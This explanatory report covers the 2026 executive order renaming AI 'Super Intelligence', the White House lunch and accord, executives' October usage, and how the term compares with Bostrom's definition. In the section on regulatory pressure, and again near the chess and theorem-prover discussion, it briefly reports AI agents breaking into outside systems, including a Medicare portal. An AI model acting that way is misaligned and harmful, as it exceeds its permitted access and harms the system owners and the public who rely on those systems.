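# Musk, Zuckerberg and the term "super intelligence" after the White House lunch of September 2026

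## What happened between the UN speech and the October earnings calls

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump hosted some of the most powerful people in American technology for lunch at the White House, and later that day he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The same day, six AI companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Trump, answering a reporter, called "morally binding". In October, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg took part in their companies' earnings calls, the quarterly calls on which executives of a listed company present its results and take questions from analysts. Musk used the abbreviation "SI" and Zuckerberg spoke of "personal superintelligence", and news reports then said that both men were giving up "AI"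 under pressure from the president.

The executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies under him about what to call a technology. Musk and Zuckerberg don't work for any of them. Musk is chief executive of the car maker Tesla and also runs the rocket company SpaceX and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and is still its chief executive. If the two men did change their vocabulary, the order alone can't be the reason, so it helps to know what else happened that autumn and when.

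### The search for a name

Before settling on a new name for AI, Trump ran several polls in September on Truth Social, his social media platform, asking his followers what to call it. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. Trump ended up with "Super Intelligence" "after several polls and revisions", according to Novak (2026) in *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI*. During the same days, Trump also called for a new "AI Force", so he was still using the old term himself.

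Trump announced the change on Tuesday 22 September, in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". All United States documents would use "super" instead from then on, and he hoped other countries would do the same. Walker, who reported the speech for Axios, pointed out that superintelligence already meant an intelligence beyond the human kind, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that meaning. The White House did not immediately reply when Axios asked. Trump also spoke at length against control of AI, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and likening people who warn of disaster to those who warn about the climate.

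By 22 September, a week before the lunch, anyone who followed the news, and certainly anyone with a Washington office, knew which word the president wanted.

Two days later, on Thursday 24 September, Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and many of the same executives came. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) lists Musk, Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, among the guests, with Musk at Trump's table. Musk and Zuckerberg were thus at the White House twice within a week. On the night of 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the visit. Based on this American account, Pearl (2026) reported in *Trump Gets Xi to Agree to Call AI 'Super Intelligence'* that Xi had also accepted the new term. By then the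 president's staff were correcting people in public. Novak describes Sebastian Gorka, a Trump adviser, scolding a television anchor over the term.

### The pressure for regulation

That month, parts of the industry were themselves asking for more government oversight. On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a post calling for a controlled slowdown of AI development, and Altman endorsed it, according to McKay (2026), in *AI CEOs Predictably Suck Up to Trump Amid 'AI Pause' Debate*. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) from both men's companies had broken into outside computer systems, and one of OpenAI's had got into an Australian Medicare portal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*. OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, a delay that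 The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reports alongside the lunch. On the day of the lunch, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among a group of researchers who warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins began. There were also public protests against data centers and worry about jobs, and Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) cites, at second hand, a poll in which 68% backed a bill to slow AI down. Trump answered Amodei on 14 September with a post that ruled out a pause ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"), although, as Walker reported, advisers were warning him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections.

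Even so, Trump had Amodei to a private dinner on Sunday 27 September, two days before the lunch.

### The lunch of 29 September

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted the lunch. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), published at 9:40 that morning Washington time, put the number of names confirmed so far at 31. The article accounts for 29 people, and the two hosts would make up the difference.

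Nineteen of the 29 came from business. They included the heads of the big AI developers and their suppliers: Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Amodei, Huang, Su, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Hock Tan of the chip maker Broadcom and Sanjay Mehrotra of the memory maker Micron. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was due to attend in place of Altman, who had the company's annual conference in San Francisco that day. The data-analysis company Palantir had two places, for its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its technology chief, Shyam Sankar. The others from business were Bezos, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks, Bill McDermott of ServiceNow, Brandon Rahbar Daniels of Exiger, and the investors Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks, who had earlier been Trump's "AI czar".

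The ten government officials were Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Richard Walters, White House counsel Will Scharf, science adviser Michael Kratsios, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and director of national intelligence Jay Clayton.

Bezos most likely accepted the invitation to the lunch but did not attend. His name is on the list of acceptances, but Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'*, written two weeks after the event, states that he was not there. Other reports that place him at the lunch are weak evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, includes him only by repeating the list of acceptances, and Bezos had been at the state dinner five days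 earlier, which is easy to confuse with the lunch. Pearl cites no source for his absence, so the conflict is not fully resolved.

There is no such doubt about Musk and Zuckerberg. A seating chart that Trump posted shows Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Afterwards Trump took questions from reporters for about 32 minutes with the executives standing behind him. Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), records seven of them speaking: Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai, Amodei, Brockman and Sankar. Trump spoke more than half of the words. Among the executives, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke the most, at just under 300 words each.

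Less is known about what the guests said at lunch. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "tremendous self-regulation" and discussed local opposition to data centers, which he expected to become "very popular". Stanciuc, citing a chief executive who was in the room, reports that Amodei raised safety concerns.

The name and the accord both came up in the first minute of the session with reporters, which partly explains why accounts of the day conflate them. A reporter asked who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI," Trump replied, adding that the name had changed "officially today". Someone objected that this was surely about more than a name. The next question was whether the accord was binding in any way, and Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

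### Two documents, one day

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, as did Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) and *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) both list these six companies. Most of the businesses on the lunch guest list, including Microsoft and Palantir, did not sign. Musk runs xAI and Zuckerberg runs Meta, so both men whose words drew attention in October lead companies that signed. Tesla, on whose earnings call Musk spoke, is not a signatory.

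The one-page accord covers safety controls, outside audits and board oversight but creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted the next day in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The order, number 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", needed only the president's signature. Trump seems to have signed it after the lunch. Shortly before five that afternoon, Washington time, Stanciuc reported that Trump had said he would sign it later in the day, so Trump was probably a little early when he told reporters that the name had changed "officially". The order changed the vocabulary of the federal government, and six companies made promises about safety in the accord.

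Besides the date, the only connection between the accord and the new name is that the accord's title uses it. Pearl writes in his October guide that Trump later treated the signatures on the accord as an acknowledgment that the companies would use the term. If that is right, Trump himself conflated the two, and it's hard to blame reporters for doing the same.

### October

On 8 October, Trump posted on Truth Social that anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" was "THE ENEMY!" Novaknown and the Korean article *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026) both give that date. The post came nine days after the lunch and about two weeks before the first earnings call. A chief executive preparing for his call in mid-October could have been responding to the post, the lunch or both, and the dates alone can't show which.

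On 2 October, Tesla (2026) announced that its earnings call would be on Wednesday 21 October at 5:30 p.m. Eastern time. 문 reports that Musk used "AI" and "SI" side by side on the call while talking about humanoid robots. Lawler reported that Musk had already used "SI" at the White House on 29 September, when he caught himself saying "AI" and switched.

문 dates Zuckerberg's call to the same day, but this is unconfirmed, while Tesla's date comes from the company itself. In its release for the quarter, Meta (2026) quotes Zuckerberg on "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone", a phrase the company had been using in public since July 2025, more than a year before Trump began looking for a name.

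문 reports that SpaceX also made the change in writing, using "SI" in place of "AI" starting with its third-quarter report. Listed American companies must file a financial report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. Lawyers and accountants review these reports before they are filed, so somebody at SpaceX presumably decided on the word, whereas a speaker on a call may choose one on the spot.

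In an article published on 31 October, 문 opens by describing Musk and Zuckerberg as heads of big technology companies who had begun to say "SI" instead of "AI", and attributes the change to pressure from Trump.

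## What superintelligence meant before September 2026

Pearl traces "superintelligence" back to the nineteenth century, when it meant something like God's will, or an unknowable force that controls the universe. Science fiction writers later imagined artificial versions of it. For about ten years before Trump's announcement, the word was common in Silicon Valley, where it had the fairly definite meaning of an intellect far better than humans at nearly everything. A machine either reaches that level or doesn't, whereas a program can count as "artificial intelligence" and still be rather bad at its job.

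### Good's ultraintelligent machine

People have worried about machines that outthink them for about as long as computers have existed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that thinking machines could turn out cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Turing expected people to feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still switch off the power.

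Turing did not define such a machine, but I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, did so in 1965, in a passage reprinted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any engineer and could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

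Good's intelligence explosion is a prediction, not part of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone could accept the definition and still doubt that such a machine would improve itself quickly, because better designs may require new factories and slow experiments as well as intelligence.

### Bostrom's definition, part by part

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made "superintelligence" the usual word in place of Good's term. He defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to his book, quotes this definition from page 22 and admits that it is vague. Applying it requires knowing how far the intellect must surpass humans, in how many fields, and which humans it must surpass.

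The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition rules out a machine that is only slightly ahead of people. He doesn't attach a number to it, and it's hard to see how he could, since no single scale measures both chemistry and tact. He does describe three ways a machine could be ahead, which *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the study guide, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all. A machine could be far ahead in one of these ways and not in another. For example, it might do a year of legal research in an hour but find no argument that a good lawyer would have missed.

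The definition is demanding mainly because it requires breadth. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, and some are unavoidable. For example, a careful ten-year-old can always force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so no intellect can greatly exceed her at it. An earlier version of the definition, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), required superiority "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The last two are hard to test and are seldom what people praise in computers.

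The 2014 wording also doesn't specify which humans the machine must beat, and "humans" might mean average ones. Good explicitly required it to beat anybody, and in 2003 Bostrom wrote of "the best human brains". He almost certainly intends this stricter standard in the book too, where he elsewhere measures machines against the best current human minds.

Bostrom compares superintelligence with individual people. In his 2003 paper, he denies that a corporation or the scientific community is a superintelligence, even though either can do things no individual can. He argues that they aren't integrated enough to count as one intellect and are worse than a single person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. This is slightly at odds with the collective superintelligence in his later book. Presumably a group of minds qualifies once its members are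 joined closely enough, but his short definition doesn't specify how closely.

The definition does not require the intellect to be artificial. Bostrom allows for a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. He uses "artificial" to describe an intellect's origin and "super" to describe its ability, so replacing one adjective with the other, as Trump did, changes the meaning.

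Bostrom was still using the word in his own sense in 2026. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and tries to work out the best time to develop it, which assumes that it does not yet exist.

### How it differs from AI, general AI and narrow skill

"Artificial intelligence" refers to both a field and the things it produces. Bostrom dates the field to a six-week workshop of ten scientists at Dartmouth College in 1956. His examples of AI in use include hearing aids that filter out background noise, route-finders, airline booking systems and software that approves credit card payments. None of these has to be better than a person to count as AI. He concedes that there is no sharp line between AI and other software, and repeats a complaint by John McCarthy, who organised the workshop, that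 people stop calling a thing AI as soon as it works.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people in general intelligence, which for Bostrom involves common sense and the ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of subjects. The surveys of experts in his book used a related standard, human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A superintelligence must have abilities at least as broad, and must be far better than the best people in each field rather than typical ones.

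The experts in those surveys treated human-level AI and superintelligence as two separate events, so the terms did not mean the same thing. Their median estimate gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. They put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years after that and 75% within thirty. Bostrom expected a shorter gap.

In practice, the boundary between AGI and superintelligence is less clear. *Superintelligence Reading Group* lists what "human-level" leaves open: whether the machine must also be as cheap as a worker, which tasks count, and which humans it has to equal. The guide adds that machines are already far better than people at some mental skills. A machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would therefore be much better at many of them, and the first "human-level" AI might look very superhuman when it arrived. So there may be little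 gap between AGI and superintelligence, even though their definitions are distinct.

Machines have had narrow superhuman skill for decades, but it differs from general superintelligence because it exceeds human performance by the required margin in only one field. Writers sometimes speak of a "superintelligence" for a single domain. Bostrom thinks that possibility is worth exploring, but he puts the word in quotation marks there and otherwise reserves it for the general kind.

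### A spam filter, a chess engine and a theorem prover

A spam filter is AI by Bostrom's account, and a useful kind. It sorts more mail in a minute than a person could in a lifetime, so it outperforms everyone on speed. It probably doesn't outperform people on quality, since most can recognise a fake lottery win. Either way, it lacks the breadth of a superintelligence because it has only one task, and getting better at that task would not bring it any closer.

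A chess engine is a harder case because chess once seemed to require a general mind. In the late 1950s, several experts thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it needed only a special-purpose algorithm and a fast processor. In 2003 Bostrom gave two reasons for denying that Deep Blue was a superintelligence: it was smart only at chess, and even at chess it was not vastly better than the best humans. Today's engines are vastly better than the world champion, but they still can't do anything else, so their lack of breadth alone now excludes them.

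The industry calls the most capable systems at a given time "frontier" models. A frontier model of late 2026 proves theorems that had been open for years, but it also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. Unlike a chess engine, the same model can write a contract, debug a program and explain a diagnosis, so Bostrom's 2014 statement that essentially all systems in use were narrow is out of date.

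One could reasonably argue that the model is superhuman in mathematics. If it proved a theorem that specialists had tried for years to prove, it did better than the best people on that problem, which is the comparison Good and Bostrom ask for. It is less clear whether the model "greatly exceeds" mathematicians across the whole subject, since they also choose which problems are worth solving and invent the concepts for stating them.

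The odd mistakes alone don't settle whether a model is superintelligent. Bostrom anticipated them, writing that artificial intellects might avoid some human errors and biases yet run a greater risk of mistakes "that not even the most hapless human would make". Good's and Bostrom's definitions concern performance, so a superintelligence could have strange lapses, just as a brilliant surgeon can be hopeless with names. The lapses count against the model when they pull it below good human performance in a whole field. If a company has to have a junior employee check the model's judgement about what a customer meant, or about which actions are plainly off limits, the model doesn't greatly exceed humans in that kind of judgement. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may be an example, since they combined considerable technical skill with a decision that few employees would have made.

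So the model outperforms the best humans in at least one important field, probably by the required margin, but not in enough fields to meet the definition. It still comes much closer on breadth than the chess engine does. How much closer depends on which domains count. Someone who cared only about problems with checkable answers would put the model nearer to superintelligence than someone who, like Bostrom in 2003, also required wisdom and social skill.

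### Meta's personal superintelligence

Meta began using the word "superintelligence" prominently in the summer of 2025. On 30 June it founded Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that does research and builds AI products, with Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which set out what the company wanted to do with the technology.

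Zuckerberg begins by saying, in terms Good would have recognised, that Meta has seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly so far, and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He writes that others in the industry want to direct it centrally at automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole of its output. Meta would instead give every person a superintelligence of their own.

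Zuckerberg says this superintelligence would help its owners achieve their goals, create what they want to see in the world, have any adventure, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. It would know them deeply, largely through devices such as glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears throughout the day. He expects these devices to become people's main computers. He also predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. That would suit Meta, which makes its money from social networks and had been developing such glasses.

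Zuckerberg's letter oddly omits the comparison with humans that Bostrom's definition requires. It does not specify how far a personal superintelligence would exceed people or which people it would have to outperform. The letter describes many kinds of help, but helping people is much easier than surpassing them. A program that reminded you of a friend's birthday and suggested a decent present would make you a better friend without being smarter than anyone. The "personal" part refers to how well the program knows its user, which is not a criterion in Bostrom's definition.

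Zuckerberg can also be read more generously. When he uses "superintelligence" without "personal" in front of it, he seems to mean roughly what Bostrom means. He warns that it will raise new safety concerns, says Meta will have to be careful about which systems it releases openly, and calls the rest of the decade decisive for whether it becomes a tool of personal empowerment or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". On this reading, a personal superintelligence would meet Bostrom's definition if Meta ever built it, and each of several billion users would have a copy. But Bostrom also argued that a general superintelligence shouldn't necessarily count as a mere tool, since it could take the initiative and make its own plans. Zuckerberg's picture of a helper that adopts its owner's goals assumes that somebody has already solved the control problem that Good left in his proviso.

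Both readings have support in the letter, and Meta had no commercial reason to choose between them. The products have other names. The division's models include Muse Spark, a language model, and Muse Image and Muse Video, and the company's assistant is called Meta AI. "Personal superintelligence" is Meta's name for what the products are supposed to become, not the name of a product line, and Meta can sell early versions under that name long before anything passes Bostrom's test. A division can likewise call itself Superintelligence Labs without having a superintelligence.

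Some people noticed at once that Zuckerberg's offer did not match the word "superintelligence", though Meta kept using the term. On the day his letter appeared, Goldman (2025) asked in the headline of her Fortune article, *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, why his pitch felt "so underwhelming" given the money behind it.

### What other AI companies called it

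Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, before Meta used the word in a name of its own. The company uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that can surpass human intelligence, and its stated mission is to develop one safely. This is close to Bostrom's usage but less specific about how far the system must surpass humans.

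Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred other terms. In January 2025 he wrote of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also spoke of a "country of geniuses" and of "powerful AI", which he described in 2026 as technologically sufficient to do most or all jobs. His January 2025 description has the same structure as Bostrom's definition but is weaker at nearly every point. It says "smarter" where Bostrom says "greatly exceeds", and "almost all humans" leaves out the most capable people, whom a superintelligence has to surpass. A machine could therefore fit Amodei's description without meeting Bostrom's definition. Sam Altman of OpenAI was growing impatient with the related term AGI, which he called "not a super-useful term" in 2025.

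The companies disagreed about how capable a system had to be and what to call one that qualified, and Meta had broadened the word's meaning more than most. Even so, they used these terms for something more capable than the AI they already had. Pearl wrote in October 2026 that a month earlier nobody doing serious work in AI would have called AI and superintelligence the same thing, "or even close". He is right that they wouldn't have called them the same thing. That includes Zuckerberg, whose letter depends on superintelligence being still on its way. But "or even close" goes too far, because many of these people thought they were a few years from building it.

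## What the executive order requires, and of whom

Executive Order 14434 gives the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, from a spam filter to a frontier model. Federal agencies have to use the name in most of what they write from now on, but nobody outside the executive branch does. The White House (2026) posted the order at 5:17 p.m. Washington time on 29 September, and it appeared three days later in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

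### The reasons and the instruction

Trump gives his reasons in the order itself, in a passage that Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. He argues that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. He says frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence, and that they "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and nearly every other field. As they improve, he says, they come to represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traces the old name to 1955, when McCarthy used it in his proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. Trump is therefore comparing the systems of 2026 with what a few researchers had in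 mind seventy years earlier, and he is surely right that the systems exceed what those researchers envisioned.

But these reasons concern the most capable systems, while the instruction covers all of them. A spam filter doesn't amplify anyone's ingenuity.

Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from a small website that has tracked the order since its signing, quotes the order's main sentence. The executive branch "shall use" the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms, and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) lists the materials covered as official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. The order covers, for example, an agency's letter to a senator and a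 press release about a new weather model. These requirements apply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law".

It's unclear what "will not acknowledge" means. Taken literally, it might require an official who received a letter about AI to pretend not to understand it. That can't be right in every case, because the order gives way to the law, and freedom of information law, for example, obliges an agency to answer a request for its records whatever the requester calls the technology. The phrase "applicable setting" presumably confines the rule to the government's own writing. Stanciuc takes the words more strongly, to mean that the government no longer recognizes the old terms wherever the rule applies, but even on that reading the rule covers little of what other people write.

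### Statutes and old documents

A president can't amend an act of Congress by executive order, so the words "artificial intelligence" remain in every statute that uses them. Officials who cite the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, for example, still have to call it by that name.

According to Wiley's lawyers, the order also doesn't change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other technical documents. These stay as they are unless an agency, the president or Congress changes them later. An agency can still amend a regulation to use the new term by the usual procedure, but the order doesn't require it to.

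Giella compares the change with two of Trump's earlier renamings, of the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense. The closer parallel is the Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War in its communications since September 2025 but keeps its legal name because only Congress can change it.

### The definition the order borrows

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies and systems that the term "artificial intelligence" covers in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress enacted that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021.

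The definition of artificial intelligence, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Under the definition, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

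The order's definition of "super intelligence" sets no standard of performance, so a system that makes predictions counts even if they are terrible. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, by contrast, consists almost entirely of a standard of performance, which makes it much more demanding.

Trump's January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025) defined "artificial intelligence" by reference to section 9401(3), the same definition the new order uses for "Super Intelligence". The two terms therefore cover the same systems.

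A benefits agency might use a model to find claims that are probably false, an objective set by officials. The model has learned from past cases which patterns go with fraud, and it uses claim forms and payment records to score each new claim. The score is a prediction, and it influences the real world because an official holds the payment if the score is high. The model therefore met the legal test for artificial intelligence on 28 September 2026. It became Super Intelligence the next day because the order relies on the same test, although the model and its accuracy had not changed. The agency should write "SI" when it next describes the model in a public report, and any existing regulation on the agency's use of "AI" still applies to the model.

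The order also keeps the definition's ambiguities. Suppose the agency used a program that holds every claim above $10,000 instead of a model. The program has learned nothing and arguably doesn't turn anything into a model, so lawyers could have disagreed about whether it was AI, and they can now disagree about whether it is SI for the same reasons.

Suppose a company signed a federal contract in May 2026 with a clause that forbids it to run the agency's data through "artificial intelligence" without written approval. The order doesn't change that clause. The company still needs approval, and it can't argue that the restriction has lapsed because the government has stopped acknowledging artificial intelligence. The agency doesn't have to amend the contract.

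If the two sides sign another contract in 2027, the agency will probably write "Super Intelligence" in the same place. The new clause would forbid exactly what the old one did if it cited section 9401(3). Otherwise, the company could argue that its ordinary language model isn't covered, since hardly anyone in the industry would call it superintelligent. A judge might well reject that argument based on the order, but a one-line definition in the contract would avoid the dispute.

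### Who has to obey

The order binds executive departments and agencies, and through them the people who write on their behalf. It doesn't bind Congress, the courts, state governments, universities, newspapers or companies. Meta and Tesla may keep their existing names for their products, and so may firms that sell to the government. A future contract could require particular wording in, for example, the reports a firm delivers, but that duty would come from the contract.

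Stanciuc writes that Trump posted two pages of the order, the second signed by him and by Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. These six leaders signed the accord for the six companies that joined it, so the signatures almost certainly belong to that document. Even if a chief executive had signed the order, his signature would not have made him subject to it.

The president's order does not cover California's state agencies. Within a day of it, on 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered those agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. The press also continued to use the older term. When Trump talked about "SI" on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November, his interviewer and the network's transcript both kept to "AI".

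Trump may want to go further. On 27 October he asked on Truth Social when the Wall Street Journal would switch terms, and promised that "in short order" the term AI would face an official ban "in all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that the pledge leaves open whether the ban would reach beyond the federal government. Inside the Suits adds that he named no document that would contain the ban. Trump could certainly tighten the rule for agencies, but banning the word in newspapers would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of the press. The post is therefore better evidence of his wishes than of any future requirement.

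### Advice for contractors and applicants

Lawyers began advising clients within a day. Jennifer Dickey, a data privacy and AI lawyer at the firm Dykema, gave probably the most useful advice, which amounts to leaving most things alone. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey (2026) says the practical issue is how to manage two vocabularies, rather than whether to change every reference to AI. The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or operational one. Organizations may see "SI" in a federal agency's materials while state laws, contracts, supplier questionnaires and their own policies still use "AI".

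Wiley's lawyers expect agencies to put the new term into solicitations (government invitations to bid), guidance and other procurement documents. They also warn of problems if federal language diverges from international industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. A firm that sells the same software to a federal agency and to the state of California could already have to describe it differently to each.

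For a contractor, this means checking whether a new solicitation defines "SI" and reading it as "AI" unless the definition differs. Running a search-and-replace through existing contracts and internal policies would be a mistake, because some of those references point to statutes or standards that still use the old word. Changing them could make it unclear which rules the company has promised to follow.

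Dickey writes for privacy and AI governance staff, but the same approach should work for scientists applying for grants. It makes sense to use the term that appears in the funding notice, state once that it means artificial intelligence under section 9401(3), and search for future notices under both names. The order does not make an applicant's use of "AI" a ground for rejection.

### The sixty-day task

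The borrowed definition was supposed to be temporary, and the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. He was also to consult the heads of other agencies, consider changes to the statutory definition of AI, and recommend anything else the president should do to establish the new term across the executive branch.

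The 60 days ended on Saturday 28 November 2026. It is unclear whether Kratsios delivered a proposal by then and, if so, what it contains. Stanciuc describes the text as a draft for Congress, but according to Inside the Suits it goes to the president first. Kratsios could therefore have met the deadline with a document that the public hasn't seen. Giella, writing eight days after the deadline, still uses the borrowed definition to explain the term, which weakly suggests that no replacement had come out.

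Wiley's lawyers looked for clues to a new definition in a speech that Kratsios gave to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He spoke of economic growth and scientific discovery, argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, and described American work on testing models and on cybersecurity. The lawyers think these points will probably form the basis of any new definition. That seems optimistic, because the speech, at least in their summary, was about what governments should do with the technology, and someone who shared all of Kratsios's views on that could still define Super Intelligence in almost any way.

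The legal effect depends on where he draws the line. If he proposes the existing definition under a new name, Congress would be changing only the wording. If he proposes a narrower definition that only frontier models meet, Congress could keep both definitions or replace the old one. Keeping both would make AI and SI separate legal categories, and the benefits agency would have to go back to calling its fraud model AI. If Congress replaced the old definition, a program it set up for artificial intelligence in general might cover only a handful of very large models, which the White House probably doesn't intend. Wiley says the laws this might affect include the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions that authorize AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

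Congress has to pass any of this before it becomes law, and at least one member has already refused. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed on 1 December that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI" except for frontier language models near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't speak for all of Congress, but his exception shows that he would accept the term in something like its technical meaning, which is not how the order defines it.

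### How agencies have carried it out

The order gives agencies no deadline for switching terms. Inside the Suits concludes that a government page that still says "AI" does not violate the order. This is fair for old pages but less convincing for new ones, because the order has no grace period either, and an official who wrote a press release on 30 September had no obvious excuse for using the old term.

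The government adopted the new term much faster in new documents than on its old web pages. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, posted four minutes after the order, used the new vocabulary under a site menu that still read "Lead the World in AI". On 2 October Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" and no mention of Super Intelligence on AI.gov, the administration's site for the subject. A White House statement on science policy two days later used "super intelligence" or "SI" seven times and never used "AI". By 29 October the menu read "Lead the World in SI", though it still contained one link to "AI.Gov". By then AI.gov had become SI.gov, and "AI" no longer appeared on the page.

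Some officials have gone further than the order requires. Older orders and plans may keep their titles, but the renamed site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists a July 2025 order on technology exports as "The American SI Stack". The 2025 order's title contains "AI", so a reader who searches for the name given on the site may have trouble finding the document. The fact sheet also refers to the "SI policies" of the Biden administration, which did not use the term.

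The switch has been slower elsewhere. By early October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, had posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications". In December, Giella judged officials "mostly compliant" but found both terms in use at several large departments. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its program to secure the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same page.

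The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 Office of Science projects listed have "AI" in their names. One of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), would have to be renamed under the new vocabulary. The department may not have had much choice about the names, since the researchers presumably named their own projects, quite possibly before the order existed.

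## What the accord commits its signers to, and what "morally binding" adds

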